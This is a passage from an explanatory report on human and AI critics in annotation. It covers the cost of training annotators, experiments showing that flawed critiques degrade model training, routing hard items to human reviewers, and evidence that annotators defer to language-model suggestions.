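Finding and training annotators was the largest cost. From more than 600 applicants, the researchers ended up with about 20 people who wrote critiques and 8 who reviewed them, and new annotators usually needed six weeks to three months of paid training. Before bonuses and deductions, annotators earned $30 for ten videos and reviewers earned $15.

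Cen and colleagues then tested what makes a critique useful for training. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques by inserting a false claim, removing a necessary correction, or removing the advice on how to fix a fault. For example, "The man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white". Gemini also wrote its own critiques, with and without seeing the video. The table shows how well a small open-weight model performed after training with each kind of critique. The first and last columns measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of its descriptions and critiques matched the human-approved versions. The middle column shows how often it preferred the corrected description to the draft.

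| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Preferred the corrected version | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| Gemini's, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Human, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Human, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Human, without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
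| Human, after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

False claims did the most harm and missing advice the least, although the three kinds of flaws may not have been equally severe. This weakens the case for a strict critic when nobody reviews its critiques before they are used in training.

The experiment also compares how human and automated critiques of the same drafts affect a model that writes descriptions. Human critiques without the second check led to a description score 2.1 points higher than Gemini's critiques did. The second check had a larger effect, raising the score by 3.4 points.

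The comparison favours people in two ways. First, the human-approved descriptions used for scoring came from the same process as the best training data, so a model trained on that data also learned their style. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted many of the descriptions, and a critic is likely to miss its own mistakes. A newer or different critic might do better.

### Sending only the hard items to people

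A critic saves people little time if they still review everything, so developers can send them only the items the critic is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to find these items. A general-purpose language model labels all the data, and the developers train a reward model on the labels. They then use its scores on the same data to separate the labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. People concentrate on the hard cases, and the developers repeat the process with the corrected labels. According to *RLTHF*, the result is as good as fully human labelling but needs much less human work.

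Suppose the language model preferred response A to response B, but the reward model scores B far higher. The label conflicts with what the reward model learned from thousands of other labels, so a person should check it. Comparing labels with scores this way works well for occasional errors. But if the language model consistently prefers long answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and its scores don't conflict with the biased labels.

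The benefit of dividing the work depends on how accurately the assignment rule identifies hard items. Suppose a critic is right on 95% of 800 easy items and 60% of 200 hard ones, while people are right on 90% of both. The critic alone gets 880 right and people alone get 900. If people handle exactly the hard items and the critic handles the rest, the total is 940, and people review a fifth of the items. If the rule assigns people 200 items at random, the expected total is 884.

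Zouhar and colleagues tried a simpler rule for feedback on parts of outputs. They skipped the 24% of passages in which the critic had reported no errors and gave each a perfect score. This would cut the cost of annotation by almost a quarter, and it left the results of all but one comparison between translation systems unchanged.

When translators read those passages, however, they marked at least one error in about 12% of them. These missed errors hardly affect a ranking of whole systems, but they matter if a developer trains a model on the skipped passages. More thorough annotators might have found more errors. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues added so many errors to the critics' reports that a report of no errors would probably have been a poor guide to what they would find.

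Routing could also divide the work within a single response. In the economics course, the assistants accepted GPT-4o's judgements on some requirements almost every time and often overruled it on others. Lu and colleagues suggest showing graders how often its judgements on each requirement are accepted, so that they can spend their time on the requirements where the critic is least reliable.

### When people defer to the critic

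The largest measurement of deference concerns labels for whole passages. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Only some of the workers saw suggestions from a language model.

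Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The number of quotes given the label for people who based their vaccination decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. The crowdworkers became more confident but no faster.

GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted labels as the reference and 0.79 when they used the assisted labels, although GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. Some of the accepted suggestions may have been right, since people can easily overlook one of 20 possible labels. But a developer who saw only the second figure would think GPT-4 was much closer to independent human judgement than it was.

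Professional translators seem to defer less, judging by how they treated the planted marks. Zouhar and colleagues also found that translators made as many changes late in the job as early on. The translators accepted 84% of the critic's marks just before a passage where it missed obvious nonsense, and 73% just after. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), by contrast, annotators questioned a language model's labels at first and then grew more comfortable with them.

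The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of GPT-4o's judgements, while the expert who checked its scoring agreed with 84.6%. The gap may mean nothing, since the two figures cover different sets of essays, but it is also consistent with the assistants deferring slightly to the model. Contractors seldom added to CriticGPT's comments, which is consistent with deference too.

Even mild deference by a reviewer to the critic can distort a later test of the critic. Suppose a text has 100 faults. The critic reports 60 of them, and the reviewer keeps 57 of those reports and finds 12 of the other 40 faults. The reviewed list contains 69 faults, which may be more than either would have found alone. But the critic missed 28 of the 31 faults that are not on the list. If a developer then treats the list as the truth, the critic appears to have found 57 of 69 faults, or 83%, when it found 60%.

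For this reason, Zouhar and colleagues advise against using AI-assisted annotations to evaluate automated critics. Their critic was based on GPT-4, and both the critic and the people revising its marks ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, so they also recommend using different models to mark the errors.
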